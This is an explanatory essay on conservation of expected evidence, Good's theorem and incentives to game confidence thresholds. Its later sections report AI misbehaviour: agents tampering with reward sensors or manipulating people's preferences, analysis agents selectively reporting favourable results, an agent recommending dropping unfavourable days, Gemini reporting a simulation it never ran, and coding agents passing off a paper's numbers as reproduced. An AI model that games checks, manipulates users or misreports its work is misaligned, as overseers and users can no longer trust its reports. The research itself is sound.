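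The inspector's employer could use the same idea with its suppliers. Suppose a supplier pays 10 to enter a component for unlimited weak tests, and a certificate is worth 60. A supplier that knows its component is faulty would still enter it, because a one-in-four chance of a certificate is worth 15 on average. If the employer limits the certificate's value to 40, the supplier would gain nothing on average by entering the faulty component.

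But Bates and colleagues assume that applicants know the quality of their own products. A supplier who gives a component a 10 percent chance of being sound has a 32.5 percent chance of getting the certificate. That chance is worth 13 on average, so he would still pay 10 to enter. If every supplier were like him and their estimates were right, only 31 percent of certified components would be sound. The employer would have to charge more than 13 to deter suppliers who have no better reason than he does to think their component is sound.

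## Which goals make it pay to game one's confidence

An inspector who may sign once her credence reaches 0.8 can raise her chance of signing by choosing a lenient test. Whether she has reason to do so depends on her goal. For some goals the lenient test is worse than a decisive one, and for others it is no better than running no test.

### Four inspectors and one component

Suppose four inspectors examine the same component, and each thinks it is 50 percent likely to be sound. Their tests are free, and they all conditionalize on the results.

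- The engineer wants a sound component in the machine, which is worth 1 to her. She can install the component as it is, or pay 0.3 for a repair that always works.
- The forecaster wants an accurate credence. Her penalty is the squared distance between her credence and the truth (1 if sound, 0 if faulty).
- The optimist receives an amount equal to her credence that the component is sound.
- The signer receives 1 if her credence reaches 0.8 and nothing otherwise.

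The lenient test in the table passes every sound component and a quarter of the faulty ones.

| Plan | Engineer's payoff | Forecaster's penalty | Optimist's payoff | Signer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two weak tests | 0.728 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.278 |
| Three weak tests | 0.731 | 0.181 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Lenient test | 0.763 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Decisive test | 0.85 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

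The engineer and the forecaster both do best with the decisive test and prefer three weak tests to two. The signer does worst with the decisive test and prefers two weak tests to three.

A test helps the engineer only if it might change what she does. Without a test, she orders the repair, and she would skip it only if her credence that the component is sound were above 0.7. A single weak test can raise her credence to at most 2/3, so it doesn't help her. If she could not repair the component at all, every row of her column would be 0.5, because testing doesn't change whether the component is sound.

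The optimist resembles someone who enjoys being hopeful. Eliaz and Spiegler (2004), in *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?*, model a person whose well-being depends on feelings such as hope and anxiety, and who chooses information sources for the beliefs they will give him. If his hope rises in direct proportion to his credence, he has no reason to prefer one source to another, as with any linear payoff.

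According to *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), an agent's expected payoff at each credence fully captures her preferences for information. The engineer's and the forecaster's payoffs bend upward, the optimist's is linear, and the signer's is the earlier step function, which made a flawed test preferable.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent like the engineer. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof, which compares acting now with acting after an experiment.

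Let A be the act that looks best now. The agent could run the experiment, ignore the result and do A anyway. By conservation of expected evidence, the expected utility she will assign to A after the experiment averages out to what she assigns to it now, so this plan costs her nothing. If she instead does whatever looks best after each result, she does at least as well as A every time, and better on average if some result would change her mind. In symbols,

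value of acting now = the maximum over acts of Σ P(E) × U(act given E),

value of acting later = Σ P(E) × the maximum over acts of U(act given E),

and an average of maxima is never below the maximum of the averages. With a decisive test, the engineer's repair is worth 0.7 after either verdict, while leaving the component alone is worth 1 or 0. The better of the two averages is 0.7, but the average of the better options is (1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.85.

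Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when the agent can't say in advance what she might learn, provided she obeys a form of the reflection principle. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

The experiment must not change what the acts will achieve. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he checked it by lighting it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone who wants to read a crime novel and could first look up who the villain is, which would spoil it. The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize and then choose well. Earlier sections described how ambiguous evidence can break the theorem.

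It also fails for evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what the act is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside the box, because after looking they would take both the box and the thousand dollars whatever they saw, which is a sign that the box is empty.

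The signer's preference for a flawed test is consistent with the theorem. The expected utility of any single act is a straight line when plotted against credence. An agent who picks the best act gets the highest of these lines at each credence, so her payoff curve can only bend upward. The signer's payoff jumps at 0.8 and then stays flat, so it cannot come from a choice among acts. It arises because a rule, or another person, responds to her credence.

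### Rewarding accuracy

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a reported credence once the truth is known. It is proper if an agent always minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The forecaster's squared error is strictly proper. If her credence is x and she reports r, she expects a penalty of

x(1 − x) + (x − r)²,

which is lowest when r = x. The plain distance from the truth is not a proper penalty. With a credence of 0.6, an honest report would cost her 0.48 on average, but a report of 1 would cost only 0.4, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

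Choosing a report is a decision with the score as its utility, so Good's theorem covers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* credits the philosopher Wayne Myrvold with the result for accuracy. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an agent should expect a free investigation to improve her score if it has any chance of changing her credences. An experiment that draws finer distinctions is never worse than a coarser one. The encyclopedia also reports that agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes are an exception, because they sometimes do better by their own standards if they decline to investigate.

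Under squared error, a test lowers the forecaster's expected penalty from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p) − V, where V is the variance of her posterior, so she wants V to be as large as possible. A forum post on *the principle of predicted improvement* discusses a related idea, that evidence tends to move a coherent agent towards the truth. With two hypotheses, she should expect the probability she gives the true one to rise by 2V. Pruss (2026), in *More on strong open-mindedness*, calls proper rules "open-minded" because an agent scored by them never has to reject free information, and explores a stronger version of the property.

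### What a lenient test costs

Suppose the signer's employer gains 1 from each sound component she signs for and loses 4 on each faulty one. He breaks even at a credence of 0.8, so his threshold is sensible. The table shows what he can expect from 216 components, half of them sound.

| Plan | Sound components signed | Faulty components signed | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak tests | 48 | 12 | 0 |
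| Three weak tests | 32 | 4 | 16 |
| Lenient test | 108 | 27 | 0 |
| Decisive test | 108 | 0 | 108 |

The signer gets 27 more signatures by choosing the lenient test over the decisive one, but this eliminates her employer's entire profit. The employer earns 5 times the amount by which the signer's credence exceeds 0.8 when she signs. She gains nothing from that excess, and the plans that get the most signatures leave her credence at exactly 0.8 when she signs.

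He can keep the threshold if he changes what he pays for. If she received a share of the profit instead of a fee for each signature, she would choose the decisive test. But he can pay her this way only if he eventually finds out which components were faulty. Paying her in proportion to her credence would also remove her reason to choose a lenient test, but it would give her no reason to choose a good one.

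### Picking tests and refusing to stop

The signer has a 0.625 chance of signing whether she can repeat the weak test without limit or design a single test of her own, so a rule against only one of these does little. Her employer can lower that chance to 0.278 only by fixing both the test and the number of tests, in this case two weak tests.

Charging for tests discourages her from running many of them, but not from choosing a lenient one. If a signature is worth 100 to her and each test costs 20, she won't start a series of weak tests. She will still buy one lenient test, which leaves her with 42.5 on average, compared with 30 for a decisive test at the same price.

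The two temptations also produce different stopping patterns. One more weak test would lower the forecaster's expected penalty by about 0.012 whether her credence is 0.8 or 0.2, so she has the same reason to continue after good news as after equally strong bad news. The signer, however, continues at 0.2 and stops at 0.8. An overseer with the full record of tests could notice that asymmetry, but a lenient test doesn't produce it, so to detect one he would have to examine the test itself.

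The same distinctions apply to an AI agent told to work on a program until it is 80 percent confident that the program is correct. The instruction is harmless if the agent cares whether the program works and 80 percent is the point where further checks aren't worth running. If the agent is rewarded for finishing and may finish only at 80 percent, it is in the signer's position. It gains by running checks that an incorrect program would probably pass too, and by running more whenever one fails. If it is already 85 percent confident, it gains by not checking at all, because it is already allowed to finish. Its developers could decide in advance which checks it will run, or base the reward on whether the program later works.

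### AI systems that learn what to value

The optimist cannot gain from her choice of tests, but she would gain from any trick that raised her credence without evidence. The forum post *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* describes a program with the same weakness. It chooses the action that will make its own later calculation of utility highest, so it would choose an action that made it falsely believe it had succeeded over one that actually succeeded. The remedy is for the program to judge each action's results by its present beliefs. This is harder to apply when the program is still learning what its goal should be, because its later evidence then also determines the goal.

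To illustrate the difficulty, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is evenly split on whether cakes or deaths are good. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. Suppose it already knows they would answer "cake", but its values will stay evenly split unless it asks. It won't ask, because asking would lead it to bake one cake, worth 1, while not asking would lead it to cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

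Under Armstrong's proposed safeguard, "conservation of expected ethics", an agent's current credence that a value is correct must equal its expected future credence, whatever action the agent takes. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore already value only cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) builds a version of this condition into an agent's design. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize a reward signal, so a clever enough chess program might tamper with its sensor to report a win every time, which researchers call wireheading. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. For every state an action might lead to, it predicts the reward in two ways. B is the probability it assigns to its sensor reporting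 each reward, and C is the probability of each reward implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take only actions for which B and C agree.

Under that constraint its expected posterior for any candidate utility function u equals its prior:

Σ B(r) × C(u) × C(r given u) / C(r) = C(u) × Σ C(r given u) = C(u).

The predictions cancel, as the probability of the evidence did in the original proof. The agent then ranks actions by how good their results are under its current beliefs about the utility function, so it gains nothing from a flattering signal.

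In one example, a chess agent thinks with probability 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and with probability 1/3 that it is worth 1. Avoiding a loss is worth 0 either way. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, which it treats as proof that losing is worth 1. The constraint forbids this because the agent would be certain to see a 1, while its beliefs give that reading a probability of only 1/3. The agent then values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it tries not to lose. In a small simulation, a reward-maximizing agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum, while under most settings all the actions permitted to the constrained agent left the sensor intact.

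Some tampering still satisfies the condition. If the agent thought the two utility functions equally likely, it could swap the sensor's reports of 1 and −1 without changing the probability of either report. Everitt and Hutter accept that their agent might corrupt its signal by accident, but argue that it has no incentive to do so deliberately. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave longer sequences open.

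### Why conserving the average is not enough

The restriction to a single action matters because it affects the shape of the agent's payoff. If the agent cannot act on what it learns, its payoff is linear in its credences, like the optimist's, so holding their average fixed removes every incentive to influence them. If it acts afterward, its payoff bends upward, like the engineer's, and it gains from wide swings in credence. That incentive is healthy when only real evidence can produce the swings, but when people's answers set the agent's values, the agent can also produce them by changing the people.

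Suppose a household robot can bake a cake or a loaf, and its owner wants one of them but won't say which. The robot thinks each is equally likely, so baking now gives it a 0.5 chance of pleasing her. It could instead rewire her brain at random so that she wants one or the other. Its expected credence in each option stays at 0.5, as conservation of expected evidence requires, but afterward it will be certain what she wants and will expect a payoff of 1, even though its chance of satisfying her original wishes is still 0.5.

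Armstrong (2016) raised this objection to the earlier proposal in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*. An agent can satisfy the condition by asking people casually or emphatically, or by building a robot that rewires them to answer at random. It can even build one that works out what they were going to say and makes them say the opposite. Ryan Carey replied that Frank Arntzenius had already named roughly the same condition "weak desire reflection".

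A coherent Bayesian who wanted to know the owner's original wish would gain nothing from an answer she gave at random, because such an answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. The robot goes wrong because it is designed to treat whatever she says as correct, regardless of how she came to say it.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues define two properties that capture this difference. A learning process is unriggable if no policy can shift the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, which makes that average a martingale. It is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment that its actions can't change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones.

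For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent will want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it will want its opponent to win. Either way, it has a 1/2 chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still reverses its goal, because losing is easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent that asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer it gets. Its reward is 10 for getting money as a banker or 1 for getting a stethoscope as a doctor, minus 0.1 for each move. The father stands nearer, but the mother's answer counts as correct. They compared this agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal is to follow the career the mother would name if it asked her.

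| What the agent knows beforehand | What it does | Reward as it counts it | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
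| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The process is riggable in the top two rows, where the agent travels to hear an answer it already knows or avoids a question because it knows the answer. In the third row the process is unriggable, but the agent still loses more than half its true reward by asking whoever is closer. The process is uninfluenceable only in the last row.

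The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can forge the note and so choose its own goal. If it is instead told to pursue the goal that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it learns nothing about its goal by forging the note. The designers must still define the counterfactual situation precisely, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

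An uninfluenceable process can also teach the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* points out that "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is learning from an infant who answers at random. A reader suggested preventing the system from predicting how its questions would affect people's answers. The author replied that questions reveal preferences, help people work out what they want, and lead them to form new wishes, and that nobody can cleanly separate these effects.

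Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) address that problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy material to Bob, who at first rates this at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further showing at 100. A system that maximizes the satisfaction he feels at the time will convert him if it expects more than two rounds. Conservation of expected evidence cannot settle whether the system should convert him, because it applies to a fixed proposition and Bob's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that, in many settings, the system's best action is to do nothing.

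## What people and AI systems do when they choose their own evidence

People who would profit from a belief tend to stop gathering evidence when the results support it and continue when they don't, even when the evidence is free. AI agents that analyse data often report the conclusion that their instructions encourage or their users prefer. These habits look alike from the outside, but they may come from gaming confidence in ways that conservation of expected evidence allows, from updating in ways that violate it, or from showing other people only the favourable results.

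### Fishing for good news

Heese and Chen tested their model on 496 people, most of them students, in a laboratory in Bonn. Each participant chose between two options, x and y, one of which would cost another participant 80 points (4 euros). Participants did not know which option was harmful, only that x was harmless for 7 participants in every 20 and y for the other 13. About half of them would earn 25 points (1.25 euros) for choosing x, while the others gained nothing from either option.

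Before choosing, participants could draw balls from a computerized box as often as they liked. The box held 60 white balls and 40 black ones if x was harmless, and 40 white and 60 black if y was. Each draw was free and took about a third of a second. After each ball, the screen showed the credence that a coherent Bayesian would have. A white ball multiplies the odds that x is harmless by 1.5. Starting from a credence of 0.35, a white ball raises it to 0.45 and a black ball lowers it to 0.26. White balls were therefore good news for anyone who could earn money from x.

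Participants with no money at stake show how long people search for evidence when they only want to avoid doing harm. The stopping rates below are derived from Heese and Chen's regression estimates.

| Balls so far | Credence that x is harmless | Stopped, no money at stake | Stopped, x pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white | 0.45 | 3% | 17% |
| One black | 0.26 | 14% | 9% |
| Two white | 0.55 | 12% | 16% |
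| Two black | 0.19 | 42% | 18% |

The money made people far more likely to stop after one white ball and less than half as likely to stop after two black ones. The other two differences could be due to chance. Over whole sequences of draws, if x paid, participants were 25 percent less likely to stop at any given point when they had seen mostly black balls and 15 percent more likely when they had seen mostly white ones. The money had little effect on how many balls people drew, with a median of six against five.

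This kind of gaming is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. The balls were genuine evidence, and the screen showed the correctly updated credence. When Heese and Chen later rewarded participants for reporting their credences accurately, most gave the figure from the screen. A participant's expected final credence that x was harmless was 0.35, whatever rule she used for stopping. But she could raise her chance of reaching the credence at which she would take the money by being slower to give up. By the two-boundary formula, someone who will take the money at a credence of 0.55 has a 0.44 chance of getting there if she gives up at 0.19, and a 0.61 chance if she gives up only at 0.045.

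This may not hurt the person affected by the choice. Participants chose the harmful option 32 percent of the time when x paid and 27 percent of the time when it didn't. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that the payment did harm. Heese and Chen also estimated what would have happened if the money had changed people's choices but not their searching. They drew final credences at random from the group with no money at stake and paired each with a choice that someone with money at stake had made at that credence. In this hypothetical group, 38 percent chose the harmful option.

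The extra searching after bad news therefore seems to have prevented some harm. People with no money at stake often stopped while still quite unsure, and the payment gave those leaning against x a reason to learn more. The estimate assumes that people who stop at the same credence would make the same choice regardless of what led them to stop there, which may not be true.

In Heese and Chen's model, each participant is both the prosecutor and the judge. The model predicts that money lowers both of her stopping levels, so she accepts x on weaker evidence and rejects it only on stronger evidence against it. They inferred the levels from where people stopped and what they then chose. Both were lower when x paid, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.045 for the upper level and 0.074 for the lower one). The test also leaves out people who acted against the evidence. When x paid, 37 of the 224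 participants who drew any balls chose it after seeing mostly black ones, apparently without needing to persuade themselves first. When no money was at stake, 4 of 234 chose x after seeing mostly black balls.

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez found a related pattern in experiments about teamwork and medicine. People needed less supporting information to reach a conclusion they liked than one they disliked. Ditto and Lopez suggested that people examine unwelcome information more sceptically. If so, their participants may have been breaking the law by giving bad news too little weight. But participants who weighed everything correctly and stopped early after good news would have produced the same pattern. Ditto and Lopez measured only how much information people used or how long they took, so they could not separate the two explanations. The Bonn experiment could, because its participants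 did not have to do their own updating.

### Whether language models obey the law

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can therefore compare the confidence a model expresses at the start with the confidence it expresses later. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test of conservation of expected evidence. They fit a straight line to a model's credences on many questions:

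change in credence = M × prior + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Under the law it should be about zero, because an agent's prior should not predict which way its credence will move. A positive score means high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. If a model with a score of 0.1 starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, the change in its credence will on average be 0.05 higher on the first question than on the second.

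He and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama. The models forecast real events, assessed contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. A separate model estimated the credence expressed at each step of their reasoning. Its estimates correlated well with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72).

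When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question produced a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long argument. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

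These results suggest that the models break the law, but a positive score does not prove it. The law concerns what an agent should expect given its own credences, while the score measures how credences actually change across many questions. Suppose an inspector is 0.6 confident that each component from one supplier is sound and 0.4 confident for each component from another, when the true rates are 80 percent and 20 percent. If she runs one weak test on each component and conditionalizes perfectly, her average credence rises to 0.621 for the better supplier and falls to 0.379 for the worse one. Her only error is that her initial credences were too close to 0.5, yet her Martingale Score is 0.21, higher than all but one of the scores that He and colleagues report.

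He et al. found that forecasts were less accurate in the setups whose scores were further from zero. At a score of about 0.04, they were worse than answering "50 percent" every time. Timid first guesses therefore probably don't explain the results for forecasts. If they did, the models would have been moving towards the truth, and those with higher scores should have been more accurate. The conference papers showed no link between score and accuracy, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves erratic. Accuracy can't be checked for contested opinions, which have no agreed answers.

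Errors in measuring a model's credence push the score the other way, as Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show. If the judge happens to overstate a credence at one step, its next reading will probably be lower, so a high credence will seem to have fallen. For a coherent agent, the score then tends towards

−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the credences + variance of the errors).

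If the standard deviation is 0.3 for the credences and 0.1 for the errors, this comes to −0.1, and a perfectly rational agent will seem to overreact to evidence. Independent errors of this kind cannot have produced the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have made the entrenchment look weaker than it was.

Akke and colleagues correct for the problem by bringing in the reading from one step earlier, whose error has no effect on the latest change:

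corrected score = covariance of the latest change with the earlier reading / covariance of the current reading with the earlier reading.

A check on 300 simulated runs of a rational agent with noisy readings gave an uncorrected score of −0.035 and a corrected score of 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

They then studied five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they searched for the best protein, chemical reaction or material. Each model proposed experiments over ten rounds and saw the results of each round before the next. Even after the correction, the scores were negative with every kind of prompt, including one that disguised the chemistry as an abstract puzzle. The models overreacted to new data, and their credences moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones.

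Another check uses the fact that, for a coherent agent, the expected squared change in a credence p equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p). The models' credences moved further than the fall in their uncertainty justified.

Taken at face value, this breaks the law in the opposite direction from entrenchment. But a coherent agent would also have a negative score if its first guesses were overconfident. Both studies can be right, because the models in He and colleagues' study were mostly arguing with themselves, while those in Akke and colleagues' study received new data in every round.

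The models in the biochemistry study also chose their experiments poorly. The reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their written reasoning, yet they kept proposing candidates close to those they had already tested. An explicit instruction to explore changed nothing. When Akke and colleagues removed the past results from the prompt, so that the models could use them only through a statistical tool, the models chose uncertain candidates about as readily as a standard statistical method does. None of this is gaming, because the models had nothing to gain from reaching any particular credence.

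A more direct test is to give a model a problem whose correct posterior is known. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told the models every relevant probability. By the end of a run, models that had to answer without reasoning gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less credence than a Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to the exact posterior, and the best of them matched the Bayesian agent's performance. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

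In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this but, when it couldn't run a simulation, reported results from one it had never run. Once it could execute code, it came close to the correct posterior. Being able to calculate therefore brought these models close to satisfying the law, which they had violated when they answered without calculating. Scientists rarely know every probability in advance, though, and a model that calculates well may still misjudge the strength of evidence.

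Filbry and colleagues also asked models about related future events, such as whether a film would score above various ratings. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers were open to a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of inconsistency. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for a newer open model. So an agent that restarts between sessions may contradict its earlier credences without receiving any new evidence.

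### Agents that choose their own analyses

An agent that updates well can still choose its evidence selectively. Anyone who analyses a dataset must decide whom to include, what to measure and which other factors to adjust for. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave these decisions to AI agents, which can write and run their own analysis code. One question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The instructions described some agents as favouring immigration and others as opposing it. All were told to be rigorous, and none were told to aim for a particular result.

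Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents with pro-immigration instructions tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with anti-immigration instructions tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between the two groups was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Opposing instructions also produced diverging results on three other questions, about coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

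To find where the gap came from, Miao and colleagues recorded every model the agents fitted. The two groups' results were nearly the same in the first round, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and moved further apart with the final choice of what to report. In one case, agents from both groups found a small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent treated it as a possible distortion caused by differences between countries and planned further analyses. The participants in Bonn also kept looking after bad news and stopped after good news.

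Someone with a firm prior can reasonably be more suspicious of a surprising estimate, so interpreting the results differently does not by itself violate conservation of expected evidence. But when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes, opposing instructions still produced opposing results, though the gap was smaller. The clearest fault is selective reporting. Readers see one analysis out of 100, and it usually looks sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the reports, and at least two of three human experts found none in 78 percent of a sample. A reader who knew about the other 99 analyses would discount the result, as the buyer does when a seller may have run tests in private.

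Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimated it for the human researchers' immigration results by comparing them with 4,392 analyses by agents, which cost about $100 to produce. Among the humans' statistically significant results, 40 percent fell in the most extreme 5 percent of analyses, compared with 16.7 percent of the agents' own significant results.

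The m-value depends on which analyses are compared. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, point out that adding agents with more extreme instructions could make an extreme result look ordinary. They also find that the latest models seem to resist steering by an assigned point of view.

Newer models can still select evidence heavily when the request invites it. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked each for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the four. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88 percent of the time, and the highest rate was 98 percent. Someone would have to run 15 independent tests and report the best one to match the lowest rate, and 76 to match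 the highest.

Because an agent is a program, researchers can run it again on random parts of the data and see whether it picks the same analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues use these repeats to correct the reported p-value:

corrected p-value = reported p-value × selection multiplier.

The multiplier is the agent's chance of picking the analysis when its p-value is at least as small as the one reported, divided by its overall chance of picking it. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the p-value, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same. A multiplier of 2 raises a significant p-value of 0.03 to 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5 percent. The correction works only if the agent is reasonably likely to pick the same analysis again, so a very open-ended request may need a great many repeats.

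On real data, the agents did not always favour significant results. With data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna wrote that it was restraining its search, yet it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's account of its search is therefore weak evidence about whether it selected its results.

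In ordinary use, it is often the user who pushes an AI system to select evidence. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on random groups of users. One person asked it whether the new version did significantly better in any seven-day period. Another asked for valid reasons to remove a date that was spoiling the result. In a number of sessions, the agent itself recommended dropping unfavourable days. In a four-week test of a change that has no effect, the chance that at least one of the four separate weeks looks significant is 19 percent, and checking overlapping periods as well raises it further.

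Daley and colleagues now audit finished sessions for searches across time periods or measures, exclusions added after seeing the results, and tests extended after looking at the results. Extending a test this way is optional stopping, which Bayesian methods and e-values can handle. Neither can correct an analysis that leaves out days with unfavorable results, because leaving them out discards evidence instead of gathering more.

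An agent can also copy the expected answer without testing anything. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, identified all ten when they had only the research files. When they also had the published paper, the rate fell to 63 percent for Claude Code and 90 percent for Codex, because they tended to report the paper's numbers as though they had reproduced them. Such reports are false, and the copied numbers are no evidence that the original result was right.

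### Preregistering for the next model

Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to sort thousands of texts into categories. A researcher who dislikes the result can reword the prompt or change the settings until she gets one she prefers. The usual safeguard, preregistration, does little to prevent this. It requires her to publish her plan before she collects any data, but she can try different prompts on the model first and then register the one that gave the result she wanted.

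In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that a researcher register her procedure for a model that does not exist yet. She chooses the prompt and settings using current models and publishes them with a rule for which future models qualify. She then runs the analysis on the first qualifying model to come out, so she can't have tuned her prompt to it.

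Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. The second was how often people's food diaries for two consecutive days showed fewer calories on the later day, which was about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and counted a combination as successful manipulation if it overstated the true figure by at least 3 percentage points. When a combination succeeded on one model, it failed on the next 73.9 percent of the time for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diaries. They also preregistered their own study in March 2026. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on the first qualifying model released afterward.

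The threshold of 3 percentage points is low. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model guessing at random would pass it about 31 percent of the time, so a manipulation that succeeded only by luck would fail on the next model about 69 percent of the time. For the diaries, the protection may therefore come more from the fact that luck seldom repeats than from differences between models. The protocol is still useful because it stops a lucky result from being reported as a finding.

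The protocol works less well against a researcher who plans for it. When Thomas and colleagues let a hypothetical cheat register the most promising combination, the protocol still blocked at least 60 percent of attempts. The rest got through because some prompts push many models in the same direction. A researcher who registers such a prompt has publicly committed to a lenient test, so her readers can at least see the prompt and allow for its leniency, as the judge does with the prosecutor's investigation.
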